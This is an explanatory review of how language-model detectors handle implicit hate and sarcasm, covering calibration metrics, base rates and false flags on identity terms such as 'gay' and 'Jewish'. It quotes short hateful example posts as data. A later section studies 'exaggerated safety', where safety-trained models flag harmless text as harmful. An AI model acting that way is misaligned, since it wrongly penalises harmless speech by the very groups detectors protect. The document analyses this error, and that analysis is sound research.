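# Detecting implicit hostility and sarcasm with language models: false positives on identity terms and poor confidence calibration

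## What counts as implicit hostility, and how are detection and confidence measured?

Hate speech detection is the automatic labelling of text as hostile or harmless. Social media platforms run detectors on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Most detectors today are language models, neural networks that learn the patterns of a language from large collections of text. These models can recognise the words in a slur or an open threat, but they have much less to go on when hostility contains no open insult. Two mistakes are common in such cases. Models flag harmless text because it names a social group or contains a loaded word, and they report confidence scores that are a poor guide to whether the label is right. Poor confidence scores also make the false flags harder to fix. A platform could send low-confidence flags to a human moderator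 before deleting anything, but that doesn't catch wrong flags that carry the same 90% confidence as right ones.

### Hate speech, implicit hostility and sarcasm

Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sex. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label a sample of one day's Twitter posts. One of their milder examples is a Spanish tweet that translates as "Venezuelans are useless". The sentence "Old banknotes are useless to Venezuelans now" uses the same key words but attacks nobody. In both sentences, "Venezuelans" is an identity term, a word that names a social group.

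The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page has a similar working definition. It covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. It excludes remarks about states, public officials and tenets of faith. According to the page, international human rights law contains no universal definition of hate speech.

Toxicity is broader than hate speech, and researchers often confuse the two. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that launched the free scoring service Perspective API in 2017, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Two football fans swearing at each other can be toxic without using hate speech. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, and finds that some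 used its toxicity score to answer a question about hate speech without mentioning the mismatch.

Implicit hostility is hostility that a writer conveys through insinuation, stereotype, coded wording or irony rather than slurs or open insults. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Every word is polite, but most listeners infer that women are less qualified, because the warning has no point unless hiring more women would mean lower standards. "The standards committee should hire more women" uses much of the same vocabulary without implying this.

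For a finer division, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, sort implicit hate into six classes:

- white grievance, which casts the majority as the real victim of racism
- incitement, which includes praise for hate groups and their ideologies
- language that implies inferiority
- irony
- stereotypes and misinformation
- threats and intimidation, including threats to a group's rights

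The classes overlap, but they covered 98.6% of the implicit hate in a sample from the most prevalent US hate ideologies. ElSherief's team also says that extremist groups like coded language partly because it lets them deny what they meant.

Sarcasm is an utterance whose intended meaning reverses or distorts its literal meaning, usually to mock or criticise. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Sure, I just love getting stuck in traffic for hours". A sincere sentence can use much the same words, such as "I just love getting home before the traffic starts". Linguists disagree about whether sarcasm is a kind of irony or separate from it, as *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) explains. Its dataset of Turkish forum posts uses a broad definition that includes mock politeness, feigned ignorance, parody and absurd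 exaggeration, provided that the intended meaning differs from the literal one.

Sarcasm need not be hostile, even in a hostile discussion. Under the forum heading "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?", one user wrote "Minibus drivers and taxi drivers rule the world", which Metin and Keküllüoğlu's annotators labelled sarcastic and harmless. By contrast, a tweet from Latent Hatred, "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", is hostile although it contains no slur and mentions no minority. Coming from a hate group's circle, it insinuates that Disney hires only foreigners, or really only non-whites.

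### Speaker, audience and definition

That last reading depends on knowing who posted the tweet. The same is true of reclaimed slurs, which were once used to attack a group and are now used by its members without hostility. Sap and colleagues asked annotators to guess whether the writer of a post belonged to the group it mentioned, and their guesses agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Raw agreement was 94%, but almost every answer was "no", so that figure greatly overstates how well the annotators agreed, while the chance-corrected statistic somewhat understates it. A detector that receives only the text has no more information about the writer than the annotators had.

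The audience and the conversation matter too. "Yeah, right" can be agreement or dismissal. Among the non-hateful tweets that detectors scored highest, Tonneau and colleagues found replies such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", which may be hateful but cannot be judged without the messages they answer. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the Perspective API for scoring text in isolation, so that the same words get the same score regardless of who says or reads them. Quotation creates a related problem. *xList-Hate*, a 2026 framework that breaks the judgment into a checklist of questions, includes a sentence explaining that a word is a derogatory term for a group. The framework marks that sentence as containing a slur but not an insult.

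Neither law nor research has a uniform definition of hate speech. According to the survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), free-speech law in the United States protects hate speech, while many other countries define it narrowly as speech against minorities that incites violence or unrest. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions from papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots into 14 elements. The four core elements are a form of communication, a target, problematic content, and the group characteristic that the content attacks. Only some definitions mention that hate can be implicit, which the taxonomy treats as optional.

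The choice of definition affects how models perform, though not in a consistent direction. When Melis's team put definitions of varying detail into the prompts of three open models, more detail sometimes cut false negatives (hostile texts that the model labels harmless) and sometimes mainly cut false positives (harmless texts that it labels hostile). The annotators for *HateDay* counted the tweet "Greens are vermin" as hateful because they treated political groups as possible targets, and political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample. The UN's list of identity factors is open-ended but does not name political allegiance. A detector that labels the tweet harmless is therefore wrong under *HateDay*'s definition but arguably not under a stricter one. Some false positives likewise count as errors only under a particular definition.

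Annotators who follow the same written guidelines also disagree, and they disagree more about implicit hate. The usual measures of agreement, Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α, are 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, κ was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit. Metin and Keküllüoğlu report an α of 0.755 for hate speech and 0.659 for sarcasm, before the annotators met to settle their differences. In the first labelling round for *Latent Hatred*, all three workers agreed on only 45.6% of tweets. Most datasets keep only the majority vote, which hides the disagreement. Some researchers instead keep the share of annotators who chose each label, known as a soft label.

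### Three kinds of detector

An encoder classifier is a comparatively small model, such as BERT or its relative RoBERTa, that a developer trains on labelled examples. It converts a text into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts those numbers into a probability for each class. It can't take instructions, so it learns the annotators' definition only from their labels, along with any accidental patterns in the examples. Training takes little compute. Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained encoder classifiers on two sets of roughly 9,000 and 11,000 Turkish examples, and all 20 training runs took a total of about 1.8 hours on one graphics processor. In August 2026, *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) still described BERT-style encoders as the dominant performers on hate speech benchmarks. The Perspective API also learned from labelled comments. Much of the older evidence involves it,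 but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe for another system or a platform. The pattern comes from Llama Guard, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 tuned on a small set of labelled conversations. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes including a written taxonomy of risks in the input, so that a user can change the categories without training a new model. *Opir* (2026) lists successors including ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard. These models usually classify a user's request and a chatbot's reply given that request, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) explains that the standard design reads the verdict from a single output word. Hate is one of several categories in these taxonomies, so an "unsafe" verdict does not necessarily mean "hate speech".

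The distinction between guard models and encoders is becoming less clear. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder that takes its task definitions as part of the input. The encoder scored close to guard models 23 to 90 times its size on nine safety benchmarks.

A prompted general model is a chatbot-style model that a researcher asks for a label. The approach is zero-shot if the prompt contains no labelled examples. Metin and Keküllüoğlu wrote a prompt in Turkish that defined hate speech and had GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B return a yes-or-no label with a short justification. Researchers can easily change a definition stated in the prompt, which is convenient but also a source of variation between studies. When Tonneau and colleagues compared types of detector, the best openly available trained classifiers averaged 41.1% on their main measure,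 and the prompted general model Aya 23 averaged 32.4%. But the general models in that test had 8 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the gap is probably a weak guide to how today's large models would perform.

### The datasets behind most of the evidence

Three English datasets recur in research on implicit hostility. One is Latent Hatred, which ElSherief and colleagues built mainly from tweets that US hate groups and their followers posted between 2015 and 2017, after filtering out those with openly hateful words. Crowd workers labeled the tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate, and trained annotators then sorted the implicit hate into six classes.

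The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which Sap and colleagues published with *Social Bias Frames*, contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites such as Stormfront. Annotators judged whether each post could offend anyone and whether its writer meant to offend, and they described in plain words what the post implied about a group.

Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with nearly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements for each group. Only 1.8% of the statements contain profanity or slurs.

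A "hostile" label means something different in each dataset. In SBIC it usually means offensive, which is broader than hate speech. In ToxiGen it records the kind of statement GPT-3 was prompted to write; human annotators who checked a sample called 94.5% of the toxic statements hate speech. For Latent Hatred, ElSherief's team selected tweets that contained words typical of each hate ideology, so even the tweets labelled harmless tend to be about the groups and disputes that preoccupy hate groups. The harmless tweets are therefore a hard test, but they don't closely resemble an ordinary person's feed. The team also added some SBIC posts to fill out the rarer classes of implicit hate, including irony, so the two datasets overlap slightly.

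### Precision, recall and the rarity of hate

Four counts describe a detector's labels: hostile messages that it flags, hostile messages that it misses, harmless messages that it flags and harmless messages that it passes. The three basic measures are fractions of those counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hostile messages flagged}}{\text{all messages flagged}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{hostile messages flagged}}{\text{all hostile messages}}$$

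$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless messages flagged}}{\text{all harmless messages}}$$

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are hostile, so it falls when a detector flags many harmless ones. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 messages are hostile, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%. It flags 180 of the hostile messages and 1,960 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Only 180 of the 2,140 flagged messages are hostile, so precision is about 8%.

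Now run the same detector, with the same recall and the same false-positive rate, on a test set that is half hostile:

| Hostile messages in 10,000 | Hostile flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 200 | 180 | 1,960 | 8% |
| 70 | 63 | 1,986 | 3% |

Nothing about the detector differs between the rows. In symbols, if π is the share of hostile messages, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

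$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

and a balanced test set fixes π at one half, where a false-positive rate of 20% looks tolerable. To reach even 50% precision when 2% of messages are hostile, with recall still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall that most papers report, inherits the problem. It is 0.86 in the first row and 0.15 in the second. Accuracy misleads in another way, since a program that labelled everything harmless would be right 98% of the time in the second row.

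The last row is the realistic one. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 randomly sampled tweets from September 21, 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average 0.7% were hateful, and no language or country reached 2%. The proportions in research datasets are much higher. About half of ToxiGen is toxic, and 44.8% of the offensiveness judgments in SBIC are positive. For Latent Hatred, *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports 33% implicit and 5% explicit hate among 21,480 tweets. Researchers enrich datasets with hateful examples because a random sample of 10,000 tweets would yield perhaps 70 to learn from, but precision on an enriched dataset is a poor predictor of precision on a platform.

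Tonneau's team measured the drop using average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the flagging threshold changes. Detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of short constructed test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the representative tweets. A detector that ranked messages at random would score roughly the share of messages that are hateful, which is about 68% in the English HateCheck and 0.7% in the tweets. The detectors therefore do much better than chance on real tweets, and a large part of the fall comes from hateful messages being rarer there.

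On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in a sample were offensive but not hateful. The best detector did not get both precision and recall above 50% at the same time for any language or country.

A platform can raise precision by acting only on the highest-scoring messages, but this lowers recall. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. Those figures average over every policy area, including nudity and drug sales, so precision for hate speech could be much higher or lower. They also don't measure how much violating content stayed up.

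### Where a confidence comes from

Confidence is the probability a model gives that its label is right. It differs from a hostility score. If a detector puts the probability of hostility at 0.1 and so labels the message harmless, its confidence in that label is 90%. Encoder classifiers produce such a probability with every label. For models that generate text, *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes three methods of estimating confidence and applies all of them to implicit hate.

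The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it to include a confidence level with its label, which produces an answer like "Yes, 80%". This needs no access to the model's internals, but the number is generated text, so the prompt can influence it. Zhang's team put six worked examples into their prompts, with stated confidences of 60%, 70% and 90%, which may well have steered the answers towards that range.

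A researcher can also run the model several times, with a different prompt or different examples each time, and count how often it gives the same label. If $y_i$ is the label from run $i$ and $Y$ the label that wins the vote, the confidence over $n$ runs is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = Y\}$$

where the bold 1 stands for 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. Four matching labels out of five give 80%. The scale is coarse, because five runs on a yes-or-no question can only produce 60%, 80% or 100%, and every extra step costs another run.

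Token probabilities are the third source of confidence scores. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the point where the label should appear, and averages them if there are several runs. Zhang's team call this the logit-based method, although strictly a logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The method gives finely graded scores from a single run, but not every company provides access to the probabilities.

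These confidence measures can give different values for the same message. For example, a model may answer "Yes" in all five runs, which is 100% agreement, but state 70% confidence each time.

### Scoring the confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

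$$P(\text{label is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test set has enough predictions at each exact value to check that, so the usual measure groups them. Expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues credit to Naeini and colleagues (2015), sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence, say 0.8 to 0.9. For each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the share of right answers, acc, and the average confidence, conf, and weights the gap by the size of the bin:

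$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of zero is best. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because the formula can differ. Zhang and colleagues describe their ECE with a squared gap, which turns a gap of 0.20 into 0.04, but they cite Guo's paper, which uses the absolute gap.

The Brier score skips the bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

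$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are again better, and confident errors raise the score the most. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, compared with 0.25 for a wrong answer at 50%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. Applied to confidence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_R$ right answers and $n_W$ wrong ones,

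$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{c_i = c_j\}\Bigr)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. (Papers on hate detection also report an AUROC for how well a detector ranks hostile messages above harmless ones. That is a different quantity with the same name.)

A small example shows why no single one of these numbers is enough. A model labels 100 messages and gets 70 right. If it gives every answer 90% confidence, all answers fall into one bin, the gap is 0.90 minus 0.70, and ECE is 0.20. If it gives every answer 70%, the gap closes and ECE is 0. Yet the second model is no more use to a moderator who wants to know which 30 labels are wrong. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Suppose instead that the model gives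 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 are right:

| Confidence given to 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for half, 50% for half | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Only in the last row could a moderator use the confidence scores, by reviewing the 50 uncertain labels to find 25 of the 30 errors. ECE does not distinguish that row from the one above it. The Brier score does, because it responds to separation as well as calibration, but it also depends on how hard the test set is. The constant-confidence case also occurs in practice. When Zhang's team had the model Mixtral-8x7b state its confidence on Latent Hatred, ECE was a modest 0.080 and AUROC was exactly 0.500.

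Calibration also suffers when hostile messages are rare. If the detector with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate is calibrated on the balanced test set, it assigns 82% confidence to its flags and 89% to its "harmless" labels. Those figures match its accuracy on that set, so its ECE is 0. On the stream where 2% of messages are hostile, it still assigns 82% confidence to every flag, but only 8% of the flags are right. It is underconfident in its "harmless" labels, which are now right more than 99% of the time. Overall ECE rises to 0.24, although neither the detector nor its error rates have changed. The Perspective API has this problem built in because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not.

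## Why does the name of a group come to look like a sign of hate?

Abuse of a group usually names the group, so identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" often occur in a larger share of hostile comments than of harmless ones. A classifier trained on those comments will tend to give a higher hostility score to text that contains such a term, even if nobody labeled the term itself as hostile. The same process can raise scores for text that contains swear words or features of African American English.

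### How a word acquires its weight

Take an invented set of 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. A certain identity term occurs in 30 of the toxic comments and 45 of the harmless ones. Most comments with the term are harmless, but it occurs in 3% of toxic comments and only 0.5% of harmless ones, so its presence is evidence of toxicity:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{term}) = \frac{30}{30+45} = 40\%$$

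For a comment picked at random, the probability is 10%.

Training pushes a classifier towards that 40%. Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, which for each comment is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Compare a classifier that ignores the term, and gives all 75 comments a 10% probability of toxicity, with one that gives them all 40%:

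| Probability given to the 75 comments | Loss on 30 toxic | Loss on 45 harmless | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.1 | 4.7 | 73.8 |
| 40% | 27.5 | 23.0 | 50.5 |

Raising the prediction to 40% makes the loss on the harmless comments almost five times as large, but total loss still falls by about a third. No other single value would give a lower total. Training will settle on 40% unless the rest of the wording helps the model separate the toxic comments from the harmless ones.

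In logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each feature, the weight of the term would be

$$w = \ln\frac{30/45}{970/8955} \approx 1.82$$

if the term were the only feature. The fraction compares the odds of toxicity with the term to the odds without it. A weight of 1.82 multiplies the odds by about 6.

That isn't enough to flag a comment at a threshold of 50%, but a little more evidence can push the score over it. Suppose that being short doubles the odds that a comment is toxic, independently of the term. A short comment then scores 57% with the term and 18% without it.

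The 40% is correct as the average for comments containing the term in this dataset, but it is a bad estimate for "I am a gay man", where the other words make the meaning plain. It would also be too high on a forum where gay people mostly talk to each other, since calibration doesn't carry over to places where hostility is rarer.

### The Wikipedia experiment

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) traced this error in a toxicity classifier they had built at Jigsaw. They trained a convolutional neural network, an older design that looks for short patterns of words, on 127,820 comments that human raters had labelled as toxic or not. The comments came from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

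The team listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each occurred in toxic comments and in comments overall. Some of their figures are below. The last column is a rough calculation from these figures, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
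|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The association varies widely between terms. "Gay" was six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, whereas "feminist" was no more common and "heterosexual" was slightly less common. Some terms were also rare. "Transgender" appeared in only 0.02% of comments, so the network had to learn how people use the word from about 25 examples, perhaps five of them toxic. In principle, a neural network can learn that "I am" and "I hate all" lead to different meanings. Dixon and colleagues argue that with so little data, the network had no error signal that would force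 it to make the distinction.

Slides about this work on the website of the conference organiser Data Council list toxicity scores for three harmless sentences. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52, and a plain definition of a Muslim scored 0.46. The order of the scores roughly follows the frequencies in the table, although the sentences differ in other ways.

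To correct the imbalance, the team added to the training set, as harmless examples, 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. They checked only 1,000 of these by hand and found that 99.5% were harmless. For each term, they added enough passages in each range of comment lengths to bring the share of toxic examples in line with the dataset as a whole. Length mattered because toxic comments tend to be short, and long encyclopaedic passages alone would probably have taught the network little about a five-word sentence.

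To test the result, they put identity terms into sentence templates. "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" is harmless, for example, and "I hate all [identity]" is toxic. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. The team compared three versions of the classifier, training each one ten times. Their measure was AUROC for ranking toxic texts above harmless ones:

| Training data | Ordinary Wikipedia comments | Template sentences |
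|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Plus 4,620 random article passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Plus 4,620 passages with identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 |

Adding the random passages, a control with the same amount of text from the same source, made performance on the templates slightly worse, so the gain came from the harmless uses of the identity terms. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the training data caused some of the error. Adding those harmless uses barely reduced performance on ordinary comments.

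But the gain is modest. On the templates, the classifier ranked 4.0% of toxic–harmless pairs in the wrong order, down from 4.8%, so about five-sixths of the misrankings remained. These figures don't show how many of the remaining errors had to do with identity terms, because a classifier can misrank sentences for many reasons.

Dixon and colleagues illustrate the measurement problem with a simulated classifier that gives inflated scores to every comment containing the word "short". Among comments with "short", the toxic ones still mostly outrank the harmless ones, and AUROC is 0.93, the same as for comments with "tall" and comments with "average". Pooling all the comments lowers AUROC to 0.79, because harmless comments with "short" outrank toxic comments with the other words. Testing each group separately would miss the bias, and testing only the pool wouldn't show which group it affected.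 The team therefore also propose comparing the false-positive rate for each term with the overall rate and adding up the gaps.

The experiment also doesn't show why the training data were unbalanced. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists several possible causes besides the frequency of attacks on a group: who uses the site, the prejudices of the people who label the comments, and how researchers choose which comments to label. Adding harmless passages dilutes the association whichever of these caused it. The cause matters more to someone building a new dataset. If raters wrongly label harmless mentions as toxic, for example, having the same raters label more comments won't help.

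The harm from a biased score depends on how a website uses it. If the website automatically deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about being gay lose their posts. Dixon and colleagues point out that if it holds all comments for review and moderators start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### What became of the Perspective API

Jigsaw turned its toxicity research into the Perspective API, which at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. They credit Jigsaw with publishing the "I am a gay man" failure and running a public competition to reduce such errors, which few commercial providers would do. Later studies in their review still found that the service disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content and missed a lot of hate against marginalised groups. These findings are compatible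 because a detector that relies on surface features will react to a group's name in a harmless sentence and overlook an attack in coded language.

The API closes this December. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026, and it will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw says there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced.

Nobody outside the company can settle why the remaining bias arose, because Jigsaw didn't document who labelled the data or what instructions they had. It also retrained the model without telling users which version they were getting. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. Researchers therefore can't confidently use the frequencies from the 2018 experiment to explain a score from 2026. Hartmann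 and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to study the API's outputs after it closes.

Perspective's influence will also outlast the tool itself. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. Other developers used Perspective scores as training labels. A classifier trained on those labels can repeat Perspective's false flags and still do well on a test that treats Perspective's scores as correct.

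Google and DeepMind have also reported using the service to remove toxic text from their language models' training data. If the filter removes harmless posts by and about gay people, the models have fewer ordinary uses of the word "gay" to learn from. But it also removes hateful uses, so its net effect on the association between the word and hate isn't obvious.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*HateBench* is one of the better places to look for the error in recent detectors, because its harmless texts are about the same groups as its hateful ones. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six language models prompts such as "Say something positive about [identity group]" and "Say something toxic about [identity group]", covering 34 groups. Three of the researchers labelled 3,641 of the answers hateful and 4,197 harmless. They then ran eight detectors, including Perspective, on these texts.

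In September 2026, Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the tests in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and added a new set of generated texts. Their results mostly matched the originals, but almost every detector did badly on texts about gay people. They report that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about this group and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One of the wrongly flagged texts began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight".

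These counts don't fit the datasets. The original set has 222 texts about gay people (84 hateful and 138 harmless), and the new set has 314 (139 hateful and 175 harmless). Together they contain 536 texts, fewer than the 595 that Perspective supposedly flagged, and only 313 of them are harmless. We therefore can't calculate a false-positive rate from these counts.

The overall results don't fit the figure of 508 either. On the original texts, Perspective's precision was 0.774 in the first study and 0.770 in the rerun. Combined with the recall figures, that implies roughly 920 false flags across all 34 groups in the first study and 950 in the rerun. If one group had gained hundreds of false flags, the others would have had to lose a similar number.

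Becker and colleagues suspect that their thresholds caused the problem, because it disappeared when they ran the same analysis on the original study's results. They had set each detector's threshold where its F1 score was highest. A lower threshold could turn middling scores into false flags, but it couldn't create extra texts. A counting error, or a count over some other set of texts, seems more likely. The quoted example still shows the familiar mistake, but the 508 shouldn't be used to measure how common it is.

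The same paper contains more useful evidence about a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a general model from 2025. The team couldn't label all their new texts by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini with reasoning switched on, and checked its labels against the human ones on the original set. It labelled 748 of the 4,197 harmless texts as hateful, a false-positive rate of about 18%. It labelled only 270 of the 3,641 hateful texts as harmless, and gave no usable label for another 29. Its errors were still mainly false positives.

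Some of those errors are debatable. GPT-5-mini's labels differed most from the human annotators' labels on texts by OPT, an older model that often wrote incoherently, and the annotators also agreed with each other least about those texts. All the prompts asked about a group, so the 18% doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini would have flagged texts less often if they named no group.

GPT-5-mini's performance also varied by group, with an F1 score of 0.754 for texts about Asian people and 0.959 for texts about Christians. Part of that gap arises because F1 rises with the share of texts that are hateful, which in this benchmark is 36% for texts about Asian people and 61% for those about Christians. If the model had made errors at its average rates for both groups, the F1 scores would have been about 0.82 and 0.90, which accounts for around 40% of the gap. The rest could come from the group names or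 from other differences between the texts.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, August 2026) is weaker evidence, although people often find this kind of example the most convincing. It tested four models that process both images and text on 500 memes, half of them hateful. Two of the models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, labelled a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" as hateful, and justified this by describing derogatory language that wasn't there. The researchers conclude that the word itself triggered the flags.

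That may be true, but they infer it from the models' written justifications, which the same study shows are unreliable. In one case, LLaVA-7B correctly labelled a misogynistic meme but cited a phrase that didn't appear in it. The researchers also didn't replace "Jewish" with another word and run the models again. LLaVA-7B was barely better than guessing. Without worked examples in the prompt, it flagged 38% of hateful memes and 34% of harmless ones. A model like that will wrongly flag many memes that contain no identity term. All four models were also small, and they were outdated by August 2026.

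### Does safety training make it worse?

Chowdhury and colleagues blame the "Jewish" error on safety training, which teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive output, but they didn't test this explanation. Zhang and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2024, called "exaggerated safety", in which a model becomes so cautious that it treats harmless text as harmful.

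There is a reasonable argument for it. Return to the invented term that occurs in 30 toxic and 45 harmless comments, and suppose that the developer considers missed hate twice as bad as a false flag. If training counts each toxic comment double, the estimate with the lowest loss is no longer 40% but

$$\frac{2 \times 30}{2 \times 30 + 45} \approx 57\%$$

The comments haven't changed, but the term alone is now enough to cross a 50% threshold. Safety training is more complicated than this, but a strong penalty for missing hate could have a similar effect, amplifying the correlation in the data rather than acting as a separate cause. But a language model learns from huge amounts of web text before any safety training, and that text already contains the correlation, so we would expect false flags on harmless mentions with or without exaggerated safety.

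Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared models with extensive safety training to "uncensored" models with very little. They tested both on explicit and implicit hate speech, using prompts that assigned the models political personas. The models with more safety training had higher strict accuracy (69.0% against 64.1%), and the personas influenced them less. All the models had serious trouble with irony, performed unevenly across target groups, and stated more confidence than their accuracy justified.

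In a 2025 preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim reported 78.7% accuracy for the safety-trained models and 64.1% for the uncensored ones, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. In the published version, the uncensored figure is the same, but the gap is 4.9 points. The preprint described safety alignment as an anchor that made models resist the personas. The published version reports only that better performance was associated with greater resistance, and it attributes the differences to "censorship-as-deployed" rather than to safety alignment in isolation.

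This is evidence against the idea that safety training ruins hate detection in general. It is weak evidence about false positives, because accuracy combines them with missed hate. For example, if half the texts in a test set are hateful, a model that catches 88% of the hate and wrongly flags 50% of the harmless texts has an accuracy of 69%. A model that catches 58% and wrongly flags 30% has a lower accuracy, 64%, but produces far fewer false positives.

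Even separate false-positive rates wouldn't isolate the effect of safety training if they came from different models. Two models can differ in size, in the text they first learned from, and in how well their developers trained them to follow instructions, and any of these could affect how well they detect hate. Comparing models built from the same base model doesn't fully solve the problem. People often make an uncensored model by further training an existing one on conversations without refusals, which can change its general competence as well as its caution. A safety-trained model may also refuse to label an offensive text, and then the result depends partly on how the researcher scores refusals.

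A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model identically, except that only one would receive the safety examples. The researcher would then test both on harmless sentences with and without a group's name, and on hateful sentences to check that neither copy simply flags less of everything. If safety training makes models treat group names in particular as signs of hate, the safety-trained copy should produce extra false flags mainly on sentences that contain a group's name.

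## What did the 2024 study of implicit hate detection find?

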